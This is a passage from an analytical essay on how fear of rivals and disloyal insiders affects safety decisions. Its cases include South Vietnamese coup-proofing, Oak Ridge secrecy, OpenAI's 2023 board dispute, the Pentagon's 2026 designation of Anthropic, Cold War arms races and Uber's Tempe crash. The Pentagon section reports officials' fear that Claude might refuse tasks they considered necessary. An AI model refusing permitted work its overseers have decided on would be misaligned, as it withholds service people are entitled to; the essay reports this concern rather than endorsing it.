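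The low thresholds already allow for how bad a missed threat would be, so analysts who raise their estimates for the same reason count that harm twice. Suppose the analysts believe the chance is 4 percent but report 10 percent to be safe, and the executives apply the 7.5 percent threshold. The executives will skip the tests, which makes the laboratory less safe by adding 3 points of expected harm to prevent 1.6.

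## What changes when the feared opponents are insiders?

A laboratory's analysts can correct its executives' fear of a rival only if the executives trust them. Suppose an analyst who has long argued for slower releases reports that the rival lacks chips. The executives may see her report as an attempt to delay the launch and stop showing her their plans. They would then know less about the rival, too.

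Insiders are people or organisations that already have access to something they could damage. They include employees, directors and officials and, for a government, domestic companies it regards as disloyal. Their access usually makes them both capable and close, so fear of them depends mostly on beliefs about whether they are hostile. Those beliefs are hard to check because a disloyal employee has good reason to act like a loyal one.

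Fear of insiders can reduce safety even when nobody is in a hurry. Leaders who hide information from possible traitors also hide it from people who might notice a hazard. They may also promote loyal people over competent ones and mistake objections for sabotage. Staff who see this learn to keep bad news to themselves. If a warning must go through four managers, and each passes it on 80 percent of the time, it reaches the chief executive 41 percent of the time. If fear of seeming disloyal lowers each manager's rate to 60 percent, the warning arrives 13 percent of the time.

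Some insiders are hostile. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Someone who copied a model's weights could run the model without paying to train it and could remove its safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copy. A laboratory therefore has good reason to let very few people copy its weights. But the risk of theft does not justify limiting who may read its safety results, which staff need to spot dangers.

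### Armies organised to prevent coups

Rulers who fear their own generals face an extreme version of this problem, because the skills that win battles also help officers seize power. In *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge compared North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975. Both were poor, rural, authoritarian and formerly under French rule, and politicians interfered heavily in both armies. South Vietnam had more reason to fear coups, and she found that it organised most of its army to prevent them.

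| Practice | Army organised for war | Army organised to prevent coups | Evidence from South Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Rewards competence | Rewards loyalty and sidelines able officers | The chief US adviser reported in 1957 that efficient officers were losing their posts |
| Training | Frequent and realistic | Rare, since exercises put armed units on the move | 66% of manoeuvre battalions did no training in the first half of 1969 |
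| Command | Field officers decide within one clear chain | Leaders centralise decisions and create rival chains | The airborne troops, marines and rangers each had a separate chain |
| Information | Officers share news freely, including bad news | Leaders spy on officers and discourage contact between them | Some generals hesitated to plan operations with staffs full of informers |

Centralised command resembles what threat rigidity predicts, but leaders who fear insiders choose it deliberately. In North Vietnam, a single party controlled the army, many senior leaders held posts in both, and there had been no coup attempts. Security police watched officers there too, yet units met to discuss their own failures, and Talmadge found no sign that officers suffered for delivering bad news. Surveillance alone therefore does not explain why information stopped flowing in South Vietnam.

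The South's 1st Division was an exception. It was stationed near the northern border, where the enemy was strongest, and too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup. Its commander, Ngo Quang Truong, chose battalion commanders for their records and held regular, realistic exercises. Comparing it with the rest of the army is useful because the country and its rulers were the same. But the comparison is imperfect because Truong had shown his loyalty by putting down a protest movement that earlier commanders in the area had supported.

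South Vietnam's leaders had good reason to fear their own military. Officers attempted a coup in 1960, two pilots bombed the presidential palace in 1962, and a coup removed President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963 despite his precautions. There is less evidence of what the leaders were thinking. Nobody can observe their fear directly, so Talmadge infers it from weak institutions and past coups. One of her witnesses, Tran Van Don, said that the later president Nguyen Van Thieu kept good men out of leading positions for fear of a coup. Don had helped to overthrow Diem, so he knew the danger well but was not a neutral judge.

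Talmadge argues that such precautions make sense for rulers because a coup can remove them overnight, while a war at a distant border usually leaves time to adapt. A ruler may therefore reasonably accept a weaker army even if that is terrible for the country. American protection further reduced the risk of having a weaker army by shielding the South from the North. Talmadge also considers nationalism and the legacy of French rule as explanations, and presents the study as an initial test of her theory.

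Other studies support this. Talmadge (2013) found in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* that Iraq's army fought better late in the Iran–Iraq War, after Saddam Hussein came to see the threats he faced differently and changed these same four practices. Narang and Talmadge (2018) found in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* that states which organised against coups were substantially less likely to win wars, even allowing for regime type and material strength. Bausch's (2018) formal models in *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies* suggest a reason, because leaders in the models respond to possible coups by choosing more loyal but less able commanders and rotating them.

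Leaders can go on fearing insiders after the danger has fallen. *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani, 2016) found that the risk of a coup falls during long wars between states. A leader who keeps every precaution throughout such a war may be overreacting, although the precautions may be part of the reason that coups become rarer. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that leaders who have weakened their armies to prevent coups compensate by forming alliances or pursuing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so fear of insiders can lead a state to seek more dangerous technology for use against outsiders.

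These findings apply only loosely to AI companies, because their chief executives can be fired by the board but don't risk being killed. The closest parallel may be between military exercises and safety tests. Both reveal weaknesses before they matter, and both require leaders to give capable people access to things that a disloyal person could misuse.

### Uranium without a name

During the Second World War, the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the atomic bomb, which the United States was building because it feared Germany would get one first. Enough enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction, called a criticality, whose radiation may kill anyone nearby. Water slows the neutrons that drive the reaction, so a much smaller amount of uranium is dangerous when dissolved in water. Workers who did not know this could cause an accident just by storing containers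 too close together.

The physicist Richard Feynman told the best-known story about this danger some thirty years later, in *Los Alamos From Below*. His colleague Emilio Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room at the plant, and Feynman found more that Segrè had missed. In the account quoted by Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*, officials told him not to tell employees about the hazard. He replied, as he had been advised to, that the Los Alamos laboratory could not be responsible for the plant's safety unless the employees knew about the hazard, and the officials relented.

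Parts of the story have independent support. In *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2006), Wilcox, a chemist who joined Y-12 in 1943, recalled that workers had to call uranium by a code name or risk imprisonment. Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster* reports that Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, sent Feynman to Oak Ridge in 1944 because of poor safety practices there, but it is a modern local account that may itself depend on Feynman. The ultimatum and the claim that the plant was close to disaster come mainly from Feynman's own recollection.

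The workers were ignorant partly because of secrecy and partly because some of what they needed to know had not yet been discovered. Los Alamos was still measuring critical masses in 1944 and 1945. Even later knowledge did not remove the hazard, since Y-12 had a criticality accident in 1958. Its *Remembering the 1958 Nuclear Criticality Accident* draws lessons about container size, following procedures and acting on minor incidents.

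The fear of spies did have some basis. George Koval, a Soviet agent, worked at Oak Ridge as a radiation safety officer, a job that gave him access to much of the site. His case shows why the conflict between secrecy and safety is hard to avoid, since people who look for hazards need to see more than others do. But a worker can learn how far apart to keep two containers without learning how to build a bomb. Withholding even that much was an overreaction if officials could have shared it with little risk to security, as their concession to Feynman suggests.

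### Why people who know stay silent

Oak Ridge workers could not report a danger they did not understand, but employees who do understand a danger may also stay silent. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports interviews with 40 employees, 85 percent of whom said they had at some time felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. Their most common fear was getting a bad reputation, and some also expected that speaking up would change nothing. The sample is small, and few of the concerns involved danger to the public, but these fears would be at least as strong in an organisation whose leaders are looking for traitors.

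Silence also makes an organisation look safer than it is. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied medication errors in hospital units and found that well-led units recorded more of them. She favoured the explanation that nurses there were more willing to report mistakes. If an AI laboratory disciplines someone for leaking and then receives fewer safety complaints, its executives can't tell from the number alone whether problems have become rarer or staff have become more afraid to report them.

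Protecting people who speak up is useful in practice as well as morally right. A laboratory can punish the theft of model weights and still guarantee that staff may take safety concerns to directors or regulators. Leaders who treat every unauthorised disclosure as the same kind of betrayal fail to distinguish theft from raising a safety concern.

### OpenAI's board and its departing staff

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He said he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

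The memo meets the check for a recorded belief because it came before the dismissal. The evidence behind the belief is harder to assess. Sutskever testified that much of his material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI, which said in its March 2024 summary that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

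The fear did change how the directors acted. Helen Toner, one of them, said in 2024 that they kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine the board if he learned of it. They also told employees and investors very little about their reasons, though legal caution may have contributed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors lost their seats.

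In its summary, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust and said concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because directors who cannot rely on what an executive tells them cannot oversee safety, even if they know of no particular danger. The directors' distrust is well documented, but whether Altman meant to deceive them is disputed. He rejoined the board in March 2024 and still runs the company.

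A second dispute began in May 2024, when Vox reported that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise OpenAI. Altman apologised, but said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, bearing his signature, that gave the company power to take back vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could discourage staff from warning regulators. The company said its policies protected such disclosures.

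The April 2023 documents predate the board conflict by seven months, so fear from that conflict cannot explain them. Companies also use non-disparagement clauses to protect their reputation or because their lawyers always include them. The pressure on former staff to stay silent is documented, but the idea that OpenAI's leaders saw them as hostile is an inference. Whatever the company's motive, the agreements could have suppressed safety warnings, because an employee deciding whether to speak would have considered the money at stake.

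### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US defence department treated an American company as a threat to national security. According to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 and six months later demanded that it be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department replied that private vendors should not dictate military operations. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, barring defence contractors from using its products in their work for the department.

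Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes an internal memo from the time in which the department raised Anthropic's risk level because of the company's dealings with the press. In court, the government cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and argued that the company might keep hidden access to its models after delivery.

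Two courts reached different conclusions about whether this justified the designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of them. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found Anthropic had no such access to models in national security systems and that officials wanted to punish it for its criticism. The department had also acted without giving the company a chance to respond. She thought Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the department's misunderstanding of the technology.

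On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By then the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The judges relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model, its theoretical ability to send updates, and past refusals that the company had since resolved.

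The rulings conflict less than they seem to because they apply different laws. The appeals court held that its statute depends on what a supplier does, not why, so the department did not have to show malice. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". The company's openly stated refusal is documented, but its hostility is at most an inference that neither court endorsed. The officials' hostility to the company has more support, since Lin based her finding on their public statements and internal records.

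Officials' other decisions also raise doubts about how much they feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth proposed using emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply its technology, and the government later discussed using its Mythos model for sensitive work. Lin considered this inconsistent with a fear of sabotage. It is more consistent with a narrower fear that the model would refuse an order, which a government could have even about a supplier it depends on. A desire to retaliate or to win the contract dispute could also explain the designations, and a mixture of all these motives is plausible.

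Both sides claimed to be protecting people. The department feared that a model might fail during an operation, while Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable to make lethal decisions on their own, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. If the department had feared only such a failure, it could have bought another company's model, as Lin noted it was free to do. Punishing a supplier for publicly stating a safety limit may teach others to keep quiet about theirs, though it is too early to know whether it has.

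The designation upheld in Washington remains in force despite Anthropic's victory in California, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the appeals ruling "completely validates the Department's position". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

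## What did governments do when they feared losing a weapons race?

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is too recent for outsiders to know exactly what officials feared. The four checks for a real case are easier to apply to older weapons programmes, because governments have released much more about them and later events revealed how strong the feared rivals really were.

### The race against Germany

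In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms can split. Physicists outside Germany soon feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt of this. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, émigré physicists in Britain, advised the government that no shelter would give effective protection and that the best reply was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb".

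The evidence at the time supported fears of a German bomb. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Germany had an official project in 1939 and enough industry to build a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. German physicists knew by July 1940 that plutonium might fuel a bomb. Germany's main weakness was a shortage of exceptional scientists, as many had fled the Nazis.

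Fear of Germany did little to speed up American work on an atomic bomb at first. A small committee ran the programme for its first three years, and when its chairman received a British report on how to build a bomb, he filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The programme expanded after a physicist from the British project flew to the United States to ask why nobody had replied. Spending rose from $15 million in the first three years to $1.8 billion in the next three. Fear was therefore only part of the reason for the expansion, because officials also had to believe that someone could finish a bomb during the war.

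Germany's leaders, by contrast, decided in June 1942 against a large atomic bomb programme, because a bomb would take three or four years and the army needed the materials and workers sooner (Belfield, 2022, *Are you really in a race?*). Belfield concludes that the race was a mistake. Ord thinks racing was still a reasonable way to prevent Hitler from having the only bomb, even though signs of the American work slightly accelerated the German project. Ord's view is the relevant one for judging whether the Allies overreacted in 1942, because they did not know what Germany had decided.

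The case for racing weakened as the Allies learned more about Germany's bomb program. The Federation of American Scientists reports that British atomic scientists had learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but that the Americans did not accept their conclusion. In late 1944 Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission that followed the armies into Europe, found conclusive proof. In a comment on the historian Alex Wellerstein's article *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), Stan Norris, a biographer of General Leslie Groves, says he thinks this convinced Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, by early December. Norris adds that Groves tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working.

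### Could the test ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. He worried that it might start a fusion reaction in the air or sea that would spread around the world. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In the race models' terms, Compton put enmity below 1, since he considered a German victory less bad than the disaster.

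Further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that the reaction could not spread. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a 1946 report. For the reaction to spread, burning air would have to produce energy faster than it lost energy as radiation. Even with deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen nuclei react, they found that the losses were always larger. The margin shrank at very high temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could produce them. They still recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data.

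The wartime group's conclusion was right, but Ord criticises how they reached it. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the physicists had a motive to find the bomb safe because their country wanted it. He compares their calculation with one for the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when Los Alamos scientists assumed one form of lithium would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed a great deal, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted. Ord suggests that the Manhattan Project could have asked a separate team of its own scientists to repeat the ignition analysis and another to argue against going ahead, neither of which would have required telling outsiders about the bomb.

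Two accounts of how much risk Compton accepted disagree, though both rely on an interview he gave to the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives his limit as three in one million, which is nine times higher. With about 2.3 billion people alive, these odds imply roughly 770 and 6,900 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, told Horgan that it never occurred to him that the test would ignite the atmosphere.

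Such small figures are meaningful only if the calculation behind them is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation contained a serious error, and that with such an error the chance of ignition would have been one in 100. This would add a risk of ten in one million, more than three times the higher of Compton's reported odds. An independent check could have reduced that risk more than further refining the same argument.

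According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer pressed ahead in 1942, while others worked on the calculation, because of the German threat. But the first test, Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Delaying it for an outside review could not have helped Germany, though it might have affected the war with Japan or President Truman's talks with Stalin, which began the day after the test.

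### Why the work continued

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, explains that he had joined only to deter a German bomb. Soon after he arrived, he began to doubt the threat, because the work was taking the Americans so long, even with all their resources, that the Germans were unlikely to finish first. He stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut, and asked to leave when he learned that they had given up.

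Rotblat's explanation may be incomplete. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues Rotblat was partly pushed out. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen, and the head of the British mission wanted to avoid trouble with Groves over scientists who were not British. Rotblat also had family in occupied Poland. He recalled Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, but Rotblat stayed eight more months, so that remark alone doesn't explain his departure.

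Joseph Rotblat's colleagues on the Manhattan Project gave him several reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Security officers confronted the head of his mission with a file that falsely portrayed Rotblat as a Soviet spy, then made discussion harder by forbidding him to tell anyone why he was leaving.

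Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, argues that military planners were focused on the Pacific while the scientists were racing against Germany, so the two groups may never have shared the same priorities. In April 1945 Groves wrote to the secretary of war that Japan had always been the expected target. The project's cost also mattered, and in March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the wartime economy, warned Roosevelt of the political consequences if the two-billion-dollar project failed.

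The decision to start the atomic bomb project looks justified, and fear of Germany clearly influenced the scientists who pressed for it. That fear cannot explain why they continued in 1945, by which time the project had other purposes. This matters for any programme whose leaders promise to slow down once a rival falls behind, because by then the programme may have a budget, a staff and a new opponent.

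The race also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union. Its spies took detailed designs from Los Alamos, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. Niels Bohr had persuaded Roosevelt to consider bringing the Soviets in as partners to avoid an arms race, but Churchill distrusted them and blocked the idea. Ord thinks Bohr's plan would have given up little, because the Soviets were already getting the secrets.

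### Counting Soviet missiles

Soviet success also led Americans to fear a missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM, and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik. American tests that year failed. In November the Gaither Report, by a committee of outside experts, warned President Eisenhower that the United States was falling behind. If so, a Soviet surprise attack could destroy most American bombers on the ground and prevent retaliation.

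The figures below come mainly from the recollections of Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force.

| Source | ICBMs |
|---|---|
| Air Force and CIA forecast in 1958, for 1960–61 | Several hundred Soviet missiles |
| The same forecast, for later in the 1960s | Thousands of Soviet missiles |
| US intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 Soviet launchers |
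| Ellsberg's account of the 1961 evidence | 4 Soviet missiles at one site |
| American force in 1961, according to Ellsberg | About 40 missiles |

Whether the right Soviet figure was 4 or 25, the forecast was far too high. It was less foolish in 1958 than it looks now, since the Soviets had tested a working missile first and the United States had few photographs of possible launch sites. But its earliest date assumed a crash programme, with the Soviets building as fast as they could, and analysts had little evidence of one. Analysts had recently made a similar mistake about bombers. Official estimates from 1954 to 1957 put the Soviet long-range bomber force in the hundreds, when the Soviets had 30 of their newest type in 1956 and never built more than 93.

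Several people and groups had reason to believe or promote high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to look strong and boasted of producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force would operate most of the new American missiles, and its estimates were higher than those of the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election, though historians still disagree about whether he believed in it. Rendall and colleagues compare such cases to technology companies' lobbying about China. In both, they argue, groups with privileged information and an interest in competition may exaggerate a foreign threat.

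Many analysts were sincere, however. Ellsberg recalled that he and a colleague in their twenties did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. The secret studies the analysts read all started from the same mistaken forecasts, so reading more of them made the analysts more confident but no better informed.

Belfield estimates that the scare led the United States to build ICBMs about five years earlier than it otherwise would have. This is speculative, because Eisenhower had given the ICBM programme the highest national priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The scare probably had more influence on how many missiles the United States built and how fast. The correction in 1961 did not reverse the build-up, and the Kennedy administration went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, after Air Force commanders had asked for several thousand.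 Like the Manhattan Project, the missile programme had grown out of fear and had powerful supporters by the time the fear turned out to be mistaken.

Fear of a surprise attack had a more direct effect on safety. From 1958 the Air Force experimented with keeping armed bombers in the air so that missiles could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding. The flights were a reasonable precaution if the Soviets had hundreds of missiles, but much harder to justify if they had only a few.

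Correcting the mistake also carried risks. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was well ahead. Belfield suggests that this humiliated Khrushchev and prompted two nuclear tests, including the largest in history. But Khrushchev had announced the largest test four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech cannot have caused it. Belfield also suggests that the speech contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later, which is plausible but hard to test.

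### Cheating on a treaty

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union then signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans these weapons, but secretly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories whose official purpose was civilian research. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, said it employed more than 30,000 people. The Soviet military ran other sites.

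Belfield attributes the cheating at least partly to a belief that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat too. Alibek's memoir supports this, since he wrote that he and his colleagues believed Nixon's announcement was a cover story. But he joined the programme after it had expanded and wrote about it more than two decades later, so his account is limited evidence of what Soviet leaders believed in 1972.

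The belief had some basis. The treaty provided for no inspections, and in 1975 the US Senate revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of toxin against Nixon's orders. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that US intelligence had also used double agents to suggest to the Soviets that a secret American programme continued. If he was right, the United States helped to create the belief. Still, a few grams of toxin are far from a weapons programme, and visible changes, such as the conversion of the main army laboratory to cancer research, supported Nixon's announcement.

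A state's decision to cheat does not show what it believed about its rival. It might have expected the rival to cheat and wanted to keep up, or been sure the rival had disarmed and seen a chance to be the only one with the weapons. The Soviet Union also had domestic motives. It had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov promoted military uses of genetics at a time when Soviet biologists badly needed money. According to Alibek, some of those motives persisted even after there was evidence that the American programme had ended. He came to that conclusion himself on a Soviet visit to former American weapons sites in 1991, but his superiors still wanted a report to the contrary.

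On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of more than a million people, and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and the KGB took away hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples. These showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria, which contaminated meat would not explain.

In 1992 the American biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to the city to find out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the plant. Farm animals had died of anthrax along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Together with the tissue samples, this is strong evidence of an airborne release from the plant. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that year that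 the military had been responsible.

The cause of the leak is less certain. Alibek, who was not there, heard that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. There is no evidence that fear of the United States made anyone rush. The plant dated from the 1940s, long before the treaty, so fear of American cheating can at most help explain why it was still making anthrax in 1979. Because the work was illegal, officials had a strong reason to lie afterwards, and their lies left doctors treating patients without knowing how they had caught the disease.

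The Soviet leadership responded by moving much of the anthrax work to a remote site in Kazakhstan and expanding it there. The United States had announced its halt publicly, but without inspections the Soviets could dismiss the announcement as a trick. It therefore restrained them no more than a halt that the rival does not see in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Locks and a direct line

Cold War rivals did not always sacrifice safety. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft with little more than a sentry to prevent their use. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links, locks that prevented detonation without a code, for the weapons assigned to NATO. American officials soon described the idea in public, partly to encourage the Soviets to adopt something similar.

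A year later the two governments set up a hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis, a long message from Khrushchev had taken about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in a form he could read. The hotline was much faster. The leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when Washington explained movements of American ships that Moscow might have taken for preparations to attack.

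Governments could adopt these measures despite their rivalry because they lost little military strength by doing so. A lock that opens with a code barely weakens a deterrent, unlike the precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, and it reduces the chance that a rogue officer or a thief will start a war. It also protects the country that installs it even if the rival installs nothing, so neither side has to trust the other. Political leaders had another motive, because locks gave them more control over their own armed forces.

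The hotline required cooperation, but both sides could see whether it worked, and neither gained an advantage from it. Ideas about arms control also helped. Belfield notes that several influential books on the subject appeared in 1960 and 1961, and that members of a joint Harvard–MIT seminar went into government and later contributed to the first US–Soviet arms control agreement in 1972.

The armed forces resisted safety measures that slowed the use of weapons. American missile submarines carried no comparable locks until the 1990s, because the Navy feared that a crew might be cut off from its commanders in a war. The Air Force kept armed bombers in the air until 1968, despite Goldsboro and a serious accident in Spain, and stopped only after another crash, this time in Greenland. By then, protected missiles could survive an attack, so the flights added less to deterrence than they had in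 1961.

An AI laboratory could find similar measures by asking which precautions would put it at little disadvantage in a race. Better protection of model weights and a direct line to rivals for reporting accidents are probably closer to the nuclear locks. Two more months of testing before release is closer to grounding the bombers, because the laboratory may fear falling behind while it waits.

### What famous cases leave out

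The missile gap and the German bomb are famous partly because the fear turned out to be wrong. Suppose governments feared a rival's weapon 100 times and were right 80 times. If historians made 10 of the 20 false alarms famous but only 5 of the 80 accurate warnings, two thirds of the famous cases would be false alarms. Belfield chose his main examples because they were mistaken races, and he acknowledges that governments also underestimated rivals. In the 1940s, for example, an American estimate held that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they needed four years. The United States then overestimated the Soviet Union in the 1950s.

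Nuclear and biological weapons also differ from AI in ways that affect the comparison. Ord points out that the Manhattan Project took place during a total war and that AI is not simply a weapon. Private companies now do most AI development, for customers as well as governments, so it is harder to separate commercial motives from fear of an enemy. Unlike Los Alamos, an AI laboratory that slows down may lose revenue within months.

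A mistaken belief about a rival's AI may also be harder to correct than one about its missiles. Satellite photographs did much to end the belief in a missile gap because analysts could look for launch sites and count them. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often unreliable. A satellite can show the size of a rival's data centre, but not how capable the models inside it are or whether their developers are close to a breakthrough.

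## What did companies in safety-critical industries do when they feared a rival?

A company hurrying to beat a rival also has investors to satisfy and costs to control, so its reasons for taking a risk are harder to separate than those of a government at war. Accident investigations help because they bring out internal documents and testimony that companies would otherwise keep private. Two investigations, one of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and one of an airliner model that crashed twice, show in detail how decisions made during a race affected safety. Statistical research on airlines can test whether financial pressure makes accidents more likely in general.

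### Uber and "the enemy that's in first"

In August 2016 Travis Kalanick, then chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, said he believed the company's survival depended on self-driving cars. If a competitor developed them first and offered cheaper or better rides, he told Carson in *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*, "then Uber is no longer a thing". He called that competitor "the enemy that's in first". He thought Uber was still catching up with companies such as Google, and expected the contest to take years, not decades, though he could not say how many. Kokalitcheva (2016), in Fortune, attributed Uber's aggressiveness to his belief that he was playing a zero-sum game. That day Uber announced a 300-million-dollar deal with the carmaker Volvo and the purchase of Otto, a self-driving truck company.

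Few executives have said so clearly that they believed a rival threatened their company's survival. But Kalanick also said that self-driving cars would save a million lives a year, which is a reason to hurry even for someone who doesn't care whether Uber survives. His head of product, Jeff Holden, was more relaxed about timing. Fortune (2016) quotes him as saying, "It's important to be not last." He thought the real danger was a rival that could deploy driverless cars at scale and capture much of the market.

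The fear was reasonable, but Uber did not have to build the technology itself. Its competitor Lyft faced the same threat and allied with General Motors. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and later began offering other companies' driverless cars through its app. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi About Aggregation and Autonomy*, Kalanick's successor argues that Uber is well placed because it brings customers and suppliers together. Lyft's alliance is better evidence that Kalanick misjudged the odds in 2016 than Uber's survival, which does not prove it, because he could have considered an alliance at the time.

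### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each change erased the record of her earlier movements, which made her path harder to predict. Uber had not programmed the car to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators regularly encountered them. The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. The operator, who was supposed to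 take over, had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

Several of Uber's earlier decisions had removed protections that might have saved her.

| Uber's decision | Uber's reason | Effect | Change after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
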